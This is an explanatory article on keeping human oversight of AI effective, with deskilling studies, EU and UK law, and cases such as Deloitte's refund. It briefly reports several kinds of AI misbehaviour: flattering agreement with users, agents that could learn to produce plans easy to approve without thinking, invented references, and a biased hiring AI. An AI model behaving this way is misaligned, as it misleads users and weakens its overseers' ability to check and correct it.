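A workshop could also use a coin flip to assign half its members the AI's best case for overbooking and the other half its best case against. Each member then writes down a position. If the two halves differ widely, the AI's argument is determining their positions. Everyone should then read the other case before the group decides.

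People may move towards the AI's recommendation because they have learned something, so movement alone is not a fault. The facilitator can ask those who moved most what they now know that they didn't before. "Patients without a car would wait longest" is a better answer than "it made sense" because it states something they could have learned.

The other measure is whether members' objections reached the final record. Someone lists every objection on the members' first cards and checks whether the record shows that the group accepted it, answered it or overruled it with a reason. Suppose the cards contain 14 objections, and 8 of them contradict the AI's view. The record includes only 1 of those 8, but 4 of the other 6. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance, but it justifies asking the people who wrote the seven missing objections to the AI's view whether anything changed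 their minds.

### Warning signs

An increase in output can be a warning sign. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science assignment with an AI agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the assignment but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, so a manager who rewarded completed work would have favoured them. Experts more often accepted finishing less to examine the agent's work.

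Every sign in the table also has an innocent explanation, so each should trigger a test before anyone blames a reviewer.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Review times do not rise with the length of the text | The reviewer had read the comments before | Re-judge 50 of those items blind |
| People almost never overrule the AI | The AI has improved | Plant errors, including some that require local knowledge |
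| Most overrides turn out to be wrong | The AI has improved and people have not adjusted | Ask for a fact the AI lacked before each override |
| First answers disagree with the AI far more than usual | The new material is harder | Stop using the AI's answers and test it on cases with known answers |
| The team finishes much more work in fewer hours | The tool saves time | Check a sample of finished work from start to finish |
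| Written reasons repeat the AI's phrases | The AI's argument was good | Ask the writer for the best case against the decision |
| Views on fairness move towards the AI's | People learned something | Have the AI argue the other side, and ask again |
| Objections disappear from the record | The group answered them but nobody wrote it down | Ask the people who raised them, and reopen the decision if needed |

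The hospital should decide what counts as "almost never" or "far more than usual" before it looks at the figures, or it will be tempted to explain away whatever it finds. It should also expect false alarms. If each of the eight signs has a 5% chance of appearing in a given month when nothing is wrong, independently of the others, at least one will appear in about a third of months. Most of the responses are therefore small enough to carry out while work continues. A sudden jump in disagreement is the exception, because it may mean the AI has broken down.

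## Keeping the skill that checking needs

A clerk who is good at checking the AI this year may be bad at it in five years. Asha catches most of the AI's mistakes about appointment letters because she has sorted thousands of comments herself. If the AI does all the sorting, she stops practising the skill she needs to check it, and a colleague who joins next year will never have practised it.

Someone who checks badly may have lost the skill, may never have acquired it, or may have it but not use it, and each of these problems needs a different remedy.

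| Problem | At the hospital | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Lost the skill | Asha can no longer tell a complaint about the letter from one about a clinic that changed its dates | Practice |
| Never acquired it | A new clerk has only ever approved the AI's labels | Training |
| Has it but does not use it | Asha could still tell the difference, but skims because the AI is usually right | A reason to concentrate |

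The hospital can tell these apart by giving Asha an unaided test that she knows about and has a reason to do well on. If she scores as well as she did three years ago, she still has the skill. The comparison requires an earlier score, so the hospital should start testing before anyone seems to be getting worse.

### Doctors who found fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The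 study compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in roughly the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced.

The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards. This fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

These doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, so they are unlikely to have forgotten in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. If so, they still had the skill but did not fully use it, although the paper's title calls the effect "deskilling".

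The study did not randomise when centres started using AI, so AI may also have had little to do with the fall in adenoma detection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. The two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand had the largest falls, which would be expected if their earlier rates were partly luck.

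The results with AI are also hard to interpret. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a slightly lower share than they had found without it in the earlier period. Tools of this kind usually raise detection, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials exaggerate the benefit of AI because exposure to it makes doctors worse when they work without it. The data fit either explanation. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

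### No lasting loss in Norway

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

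| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly, and the confidence intervals exclude a fall as large as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors seemed to improve after using AI, but this gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, because some of those who found fewer polyps did very few colonoscopies in the last phase. No group trained without AI, so the trial cannot show whether these doctors would have learned more without it.

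Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest the effect may be temporary. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which a less attentive doctor may be more likely to miss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

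### Learning less with AI

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with students who practised mathematics alone, those who practised with GPT-4 scored 48% higher during practice but 17% lower in an exam without it. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), a version of the AI designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm.

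*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment for people who check AI. Software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI, then took a test. Among the 52 participants, those who learned with AI scored 50% on average and those who learned without it scored 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the score without AI, though it is often reported as a 17% fall. It was especially clear in debugging, the skill of finding errors in code. AI did not save a significant amount of time on average.

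How people used the AI seems to matter. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Study* (2026), developers who asked it about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the developers chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that using AI for only about 15 minutes hurt people's performance once they had to work without it. In their second experiment, adults solved fraction problems with or without GPT-5, and those who had it lost access without warning before the last three problems. On those three, they got 71% right, while the others got 77%. Those who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers got 65%, and those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76%,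 though again participants chose for themselves how to use it.

The gap may reflect missed practice and lower effort rather than people forgetting fractions in a quarter of an hour. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, and nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right.

Good results with AI can also hide a lack of skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after they had access to AI. Predictions based on their scores with AI overestimated how well they did without it afterwards. A manager who promotes a clerk to reviewer because of work done with AI could overestimate the clerk's skill in the same way.

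Using AI does not always harm later performance. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people who had used AI did no worse on a follow-up exercise without it, and less educated participants did modestly better. This test was also short-term. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* concludes that the experiments on learning do not by themselves establish lasting loss of skill.

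### Consultants outside their specialism

In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group data-science tasks outside their usual skills and analysed results from the 487 who finished. They had assigned half of these consultants GPT-4 and training in using it, and the others training in using web resources. The consultants with GPT-4 scored 49, 20 and 18 percentage points higher on the three tasks. Afterwards, both groups answered five technical questions without AI, and the GPT-4 group did no better.

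The GPT-4 group did no worse either, so this is evidence that good work with AI does not show understanding, not that AI damaged anything. Three hours of work may be too little for anyone to learn much. The GPT-4 group also became more likely to think that ChatGPT could solve problems it could not, which is more worrying for checking. Wiles and colleagues suggest that teams may benefit from having someone with deep knowledge of data science evaluate the work.

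*The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises a study of more than 200 consultants at one firm. The 14% who did the analysis themselves and used AI for specific help made the most accurate recommendations and improved their knowledge of the subject. The 27% who handed the whole problem to the AI gained neither subject knowledge nor skill with AI. However, the consultants chose how to work, so the first group may have known more to begin with. The study also covered only one task, so it is weak evidence about how expertise develops.

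### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, weakens the skills that overseers need. The more an agent does, the less often its user has to look for evidence, question a claim or consider an alternative. Those skills fade, and beginners never develop them. The user also loses track of what the agent is doing, and so is least ready to step in when something unusual happens.

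A feedback loop is also possible, because developers often train AI on people's reactions to it. If tired users approve plans that are fluent and easy to skim, and developers count those approvals as successes, the next agent will learn to produce plans that are even easier to approve without thinking.

The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues describe it as a risk and do not show that it is happening. Most of the experiments above also tested people who used AI to do a task, not people whose job was to check its output. A clerk who sorts a comment before looking at the AI's answer still practises sorting while overseeing the AI. The argument therefore applies much better to approving AI output than to checking it independently.

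Mitchell and colleagues also cite a brain-recording study from the MIT Media Lab, which deserves more caution than it usually gets. Kosmyna and colleagues split 54 people into three groups of 18, which wrote essays with an LLM, with a search engine or with no tools. They reported weaker connections between brain areas in the LLM group, whose members were also worse at quoting their own essays. Only 18 people returned for a final session, in which some switched from the LLM to writing alone and others did the reverse.

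In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that such a study would need about 159 people. They also point out that the original paper reports opposite directions for the same final-session result in two places, and that weaker connectivity need not mean less thinking. People probably think less about an essay when an LLM writes part of it, but the original study cannot show that they become less able to think.

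Mitchell and colleagues discuss another objection, that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions and asks people to authorise them. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. These are good reasons not to count on adaptation, but they do not show that people will fail to adapt.

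The proposed remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between aided and unaided versions of a task, retraining, breaks, and lessons in noticing when one's attention is slipping. Another is to assign oversight to people who know the work, do not benefit from approving it and have no volume targets. A reviewer who misses planted errors could be given a break or retraining.

The Polish study suggests that rotation may not be enough. Its doctors already worked with AI on some days and without it on others, and they did roughly half of their colonoscopies in the later period unaided. If AI caused the fall in detection, it did so even though the doctors often worked without it. People probably also need feedback on their unaided work and a reason to do it well.

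### Which skills to give up

Organisations regularly give up skills, and they are often right to. Nobody minds that few finance managers can still do long division quickly. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre on the Polish study summed up one side of the argument about losing skills as "who cares if more cancer is identified", and the other as the worry that a biased AI could make mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

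A useful test is whether the organisation would notice an error if nobody had the skill.

| Skill | Would the hospital notice an error without it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying scores by weights | Yes, a spreadsheet can check the sum | Give it up |
| Tidying workshop notes | Yes, the people who were there would complain | Give it up |
| Forecasting next month's attendance | Yes, within weeks | Keep it in one or two people |
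| Forecasting what a new scheme would achieve | Only after a year, and never if the hospital rejects the scheme | Keep it |
| Finding themes in comments | Probably not, because a missing theme leaves no trace | Keep it |

By this test, doctors should keep the ability to find adenomas even if AI finds more of them, because nobody notices a missed adenoma at the time.

The test can give the wrong answer if managers overestimate what they would notice. They can check this by giving old work with planted errors to someone who lacks the skill. The hospital may also need to keep a few skills that fail the test, in case the AI is unavailable when the work is urgent.

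### A routine for the hospital

Suppose the hospital goes on collecting about 600 comments every quarter. Its staff could keep up their skills with the following routine.

| Who | How often | Practice without AI | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitator and a booking clerk | Every quarter | Each sorts the same 60 random comments and lists the themes | They compare their answers with each other, then with the AI's |
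| Analyst | Every month | Forecasts missed appointments at three clinics | The actual number a month later |
| Facilitator | One workshop in four | Draws the causal map with the group, with no AI draft | The AI's map, which the group sees afterwards |
| New clerk | Before using AI | Sorts 200 comments | An experienced clerk discusses the mistakes |

Sixty comments would take each person about an hour and a half at the pace of the reviewers who tested the Department for Transport's tool. The hospital can also use this work as a small blind check of the AI. One quarter's 60 comments are too few to show a gradual loss of skill, because someone who agrees with the settled answer on 48 of them (80%) could have a true rate from about 68% to 89%. After four quarters, the same rate on 240 comments would narrow that range to about 74% to 85%.

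Newcomers get less done while they train without AI. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* cites a study of 5,000 customer service agents in which AI made novices and less skilled workers 34% more productive but did little for the most experienced. So the people who most need to practise without AI also gain the most from using it. But 200 comments take less than six hours at the same pace, which is a short time if the clerk will spend years checking the AI's work. Once the clerk starts using AI, it would be sensible to ask it for explanations and hints before answers.

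None of these studies tested this routine or compared practice schedules. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular practice but do not say how often. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote both colonoscopy studies, as saying, "There is no established solution against deskilling right now." Quarterly practice is a guess based on when the comments arrive, and 200 comments is a guess about how many a beginner needs.

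The hospital group could improve on these guesses by comparing its sites. Clerks at some sites, chosen at random, could practise every month and those at the others every quarter, and all of them could take the same unaided test after a year. With only a few clerks at each site, the test would reveal only a large difference. If none appears, the group can choose quarterly practice, which takes less time, and keep testing.

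## What rules require of the person in the loop, and who answers when checking fails

Most of the checks described so far are voluntary. The main laws on human oversight apply when AI affects a particular person, such as someone applying for a job or a loan. A workshop that groups comments and chooses between proposals usually falls outside them. The hospital still needs to know what these laws require, because carrying out some of its 40 proposals could make them apply.

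### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and some that are built into products such as medical devices. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the supplier must provide the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

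- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or override the output
- stop the system safely.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control. According to *EU AI Act human oversight*, Article 26(2) also makes organisations that use high-risk systems responsible for their overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

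Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. The students in Skitka's flight simulator expected the aid to make more errors than it did, and still followed many of its wrong instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier object in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that the Act focuses on suppliers and so does not properly address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier cannot know, for instance, that a customer will give its reviewer one hour to check 600 comments.

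It is also unclear how an inspector would tell good oversight from bad. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a lack of clear standards for judging whether oversight is effective or whether overseers recognise automation bias. An inspector can easily confirm that staff attended a training session. Testing whether staff catch planted errors would reveal much more, but Article 14 does not mention such tests.

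None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment postponing them came into force six days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

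### Scores that decide in practice

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older law that already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

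An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person sign off whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

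The German court found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low. The CJEU ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if somebody else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. Otherwise, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the agency could say it had made no decision and the bank would not know how the agency had calculated the score.

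The ruling does not say how often people can agree with a score before the score counts as the decision. Any such threshold would be hard to justify, because a careful loan officer who checks every case will also agree with a very good score nearly every time. An organisation that wants to show that its people make the decisions therefore needs other evidence, such as the answers they recorded before seeing the score.

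The wording of the GDPR may also change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that member states agreed their position on a set of amendments in October 2026, with negotiations still to come.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has replaced Article 22 with its own version. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explained the phrase in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM stands for automated decision-making). The reviewer should:

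- assess the decision before it takes effect
- have the authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should do this for every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of how the reviewer was involved. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement either. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee who is often late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides whether to issue a warning.

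This guidance is not final. The Information Commission took over from the ICO on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the Commission's report on online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still called the guidance "forthcoming". A statutory code will follow, and Arnold & Porter expects that courts will have to take it into account (*The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

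The draft criteria would rule out the worst rubber-stamping, but they cover how the review is set up, not whether it works. Tom, the clerk who caught 4 of the AI's 30 errors, could meet all the criteria. Requiring a review of every decision may make each review worse if the organisation doesn't add staff.

UK law allows an organisation to automate a significant decision openly, but the organisation must then tell people about the decision and let them put their case, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The rules are stricter if the decision uses sensitive information such as health data, so a hospital has less freedom to automate than a shop.

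### Which of the hospital's uses are covered

If the invented hospital group is in the UK, its uses of AI might fall as follows under the rules on automated decisions.

| Use of AI | Is it a decision about a person? | Do the rules apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting 600 comments into themes | No | No |
| Scoring 40 proposals | No | No |
| Choosing which patients get a reminder call | Yes, but with a small effect | Probably not |
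| Putting patients who are likely to miss appointments into overbooked slots | Yes, and it may affect their care | Possibly, if nobody properly reviews each case |

The workshop can therefore choose overbooking without coming under these rules, but the hospital may come under them when it starts to overbook. It would be sensible to check whether the hospital will before funding the proposal.

Other parts of data protection law still cover the comments, because patients may have mentioned their names or illnesses. But no rule described here requires the hospital to notice that the AI has split up the eleven comments about unreadable letters.

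### What professional bodies ask

Professional codes could fill some of this gap. The International Association of Facilitators expects AI to increase demand for skilled facilitators and encourages members to experiment with it, but its page on AI lists no duties. Its general code of ethics is more useful because it tells members to avoid methods they lack the skill to use, and not to report what individuals in a group said without consent. A facilitator who follows it should not paste the 600 comments into a public chatbot without permission, or present themes from a tool they don't understand.

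Consultants have similar general duties. The Institute of Management Consultants USA asks its members to accept only work they have the experience and competence to do. The international ethics code for accountants binds some staff at the large consulting firms. Since December 2024, it has required accountants who intend to use a technology's output to determine whether it is appropriate for the purpose.

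These duties are sensible but broad, and many facilitators and consultants belong to no such body. In practice, the client's contract may matter more.

### Deloitte's refund

In 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to return part of its fee for a government report. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned the report for about A$440,000 to review a system that automatically penalises jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. After the department published it, Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book that did not exist. He found up to 20 errors, including references to non-existent research and an invented quotation from a court judgment.

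In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte did not publicly blame the tool for the errors, but models of that generation were known for inventing plausible references. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

Either nobody looked up every reference before publication, or nobody acted on what they found. The original list had 141 entries, so at three minutes each, one person could have checked them all in about seven hours. Checking whether a book exists is much easier than checking a forecast, because the question has a definite answer. It also requires little expertise, although expertise alerted Rudge to the problem.

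Correcting the references did not prove the analysis was sound. Rudge observed that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had not rested on any particular source. A client therefore needs to ask whether the evidence exists and when the writer found it.

Deloitte gave up the final instalment and got a lot of bad publicity. The public paid for the rest of the work, and Rudge did the checking without being hired to. If the errors had distorted the findings, jobseekers, who had no say in the contract, would have borne some of the harm. The hospital could protect itself a little by requiring its facilitator to disclose any use of AI and to name the person who checked each source.

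### Oversight that protects the tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. Green made two objections: people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, and the policies legitimise faulty or controversial tools, because an agency can answer its critics by saying that a person makes the final decision.

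The experiments above give the first objection a lot of support, although people do better when they have evidence to check or know a fact that the AI lacks. The second is harder to test because it depends on what agencies would do if they could not promise oversight. Some would drop or fix the tool, and others would use it without oversight.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, the person nearest to an automated system often becomes a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. The operators took much of the blame, but a control-room light had misled them. It showed that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open.

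Deloitte paid, perhaps because the client's contract was with the firm, not with whoever used the tool. At the hospital, the most obvious person to blame would be the facilitator, whose log shows 600 approvals at six seconds each, but it would be fairer to blame whoever allowed only an hour for the job.

The law often holds the organisation responsible whatever its staff did. Hodge (2026), in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*, reports the regulator's warning that companies remain responsible for protecting personal data even when AI acts autonomously. Managers can still blame a clerk internally, so the hospital should write down beforehand who decides how much time is allowed for checking and who can stop the work if it isn't enough.

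### Overseers who did not prevent discrimination

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent an AI from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game where they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

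About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and the rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told people which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

People were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not stop the generic AI from discriminating. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, because people could still override it to suit their own preferences. Germans and Italians each tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

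People did not defer blindly to the AI. A conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues reports that they followed it 55% of the time, and choosing at random between the two applicants would have matched it about half the time. People also had a financial reason to follow the generic AI if they believed that gender and nationality helped to predict performance. Real employers may have the same incentive, which makes the experiment more realistic in one respect, though choosing between strangers online is much simpler than hiring somebody.

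The warning resembles the awareness Article 14 requires, yet people who received it followed their AI no less than people with the fair AI did. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Only 13 people, all volunteers, took part in these sessions, but a rule that relies on the overseer's conscience has a problem if the overseer expects the employer to want something else.

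### Making oversight an institution's job

Green proposes putting the burden on the institution. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case and approve or reject it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a promising approach. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly demands that organisations use human overseers only where they are proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

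The hospital could apply this on a small scale by testing its reviewers on old proposals with planted errors before it uses the AI on new ones. If they catch only 4 of 20, it should change the check or do without the AI's scores. It would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the model. A committee can approve a justification without scrutiny as easily as a clerk can approve a comment, which is presumably why Green wants outsiders to review the justification.

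Drawing on the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly recommends continuous monitoring of outcomes, clear guidelines for overriding, and showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These measures could reveal patterns that no single case shows. For example, a manager may have good reason to reject one Italian applicant but would need to explain rejecting nearly all of them.

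### Relationships around the loop

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one person's relationship with a machine. Professionals need to work with one another, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. AI can weaken relationships between professionals, because someone with a precise-looking score may not ask a colleague. Banks cites a study in which leading LLMs affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and users preferred the models that did so. Someone used to such agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take.

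Banks does not test the theory. Talking to colleagues does not guarantee that people catch errors, since the groups Chiang and colleagues studied followed wrong predictions more often than individuals did. But the theory fits the hospital well. Most good overrides there depend on somebody passing on a fact, such as the transport desk mentioning that half the volunteer drivers had left. Patients can report errors that nobody on the staff would notice, if someone asks them in a language they can read.

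### Alternatives to reviewing every output

An organisation can also stop asking people to review each output. One option is audited automation, in which the AI acts by itself while people check random samples, monitor the results and handle complaints. This suits frequent decisions whose errors are found quickly and are easy to correct, especially if the AI is more accurate than the people who would review it.

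Suppose a hospital uses an AI to decide whether to call the patient about each of 6,000 appointments a week. Reviewing every decision for 20 seconds would take 33 hours, while reviewing a random 300 would take an hour and 40 minutes. If 15 of the 300 are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 3% and 8%, which is precise enough to decide whether to keep the system. But at a rate of 5%, about 300 of the week's decisions would be wrong, and reviewers would have found only 15. The hospital can accept the missed errors if they affect reminder calls, but not if they lead to cancelled treatment.

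Another option is to leave the decision entirely to people. This makes sense for questions of value, and for rare decisions that do serious and permanent harm if wrong, at least where nobody has shown that people can catch the AI's errors. It also keeps people in practice. But they lose good advice, and their own judgement may be no fairer. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment had preferences about gender and nationality before they saw any AI output.

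The third option is to use AI only to prepare for the decision, such as by sorting comments or drafting proposals. This suits work where people can check the AI's output against a source and have enough time to change it. Most of the hospital workshop's work is of this kind, and its members can add themes and proposals that the AI missed.

However, preparation can settle a decision before anyone formally takes it. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU refused to treat the credit score as only a "preparatory act" because the banks relied on it so heavily. Nobody will bring a similar case about the hospital's nine themes, so the hospital itself has to check how many of the five funded proposals came from outside those themes.
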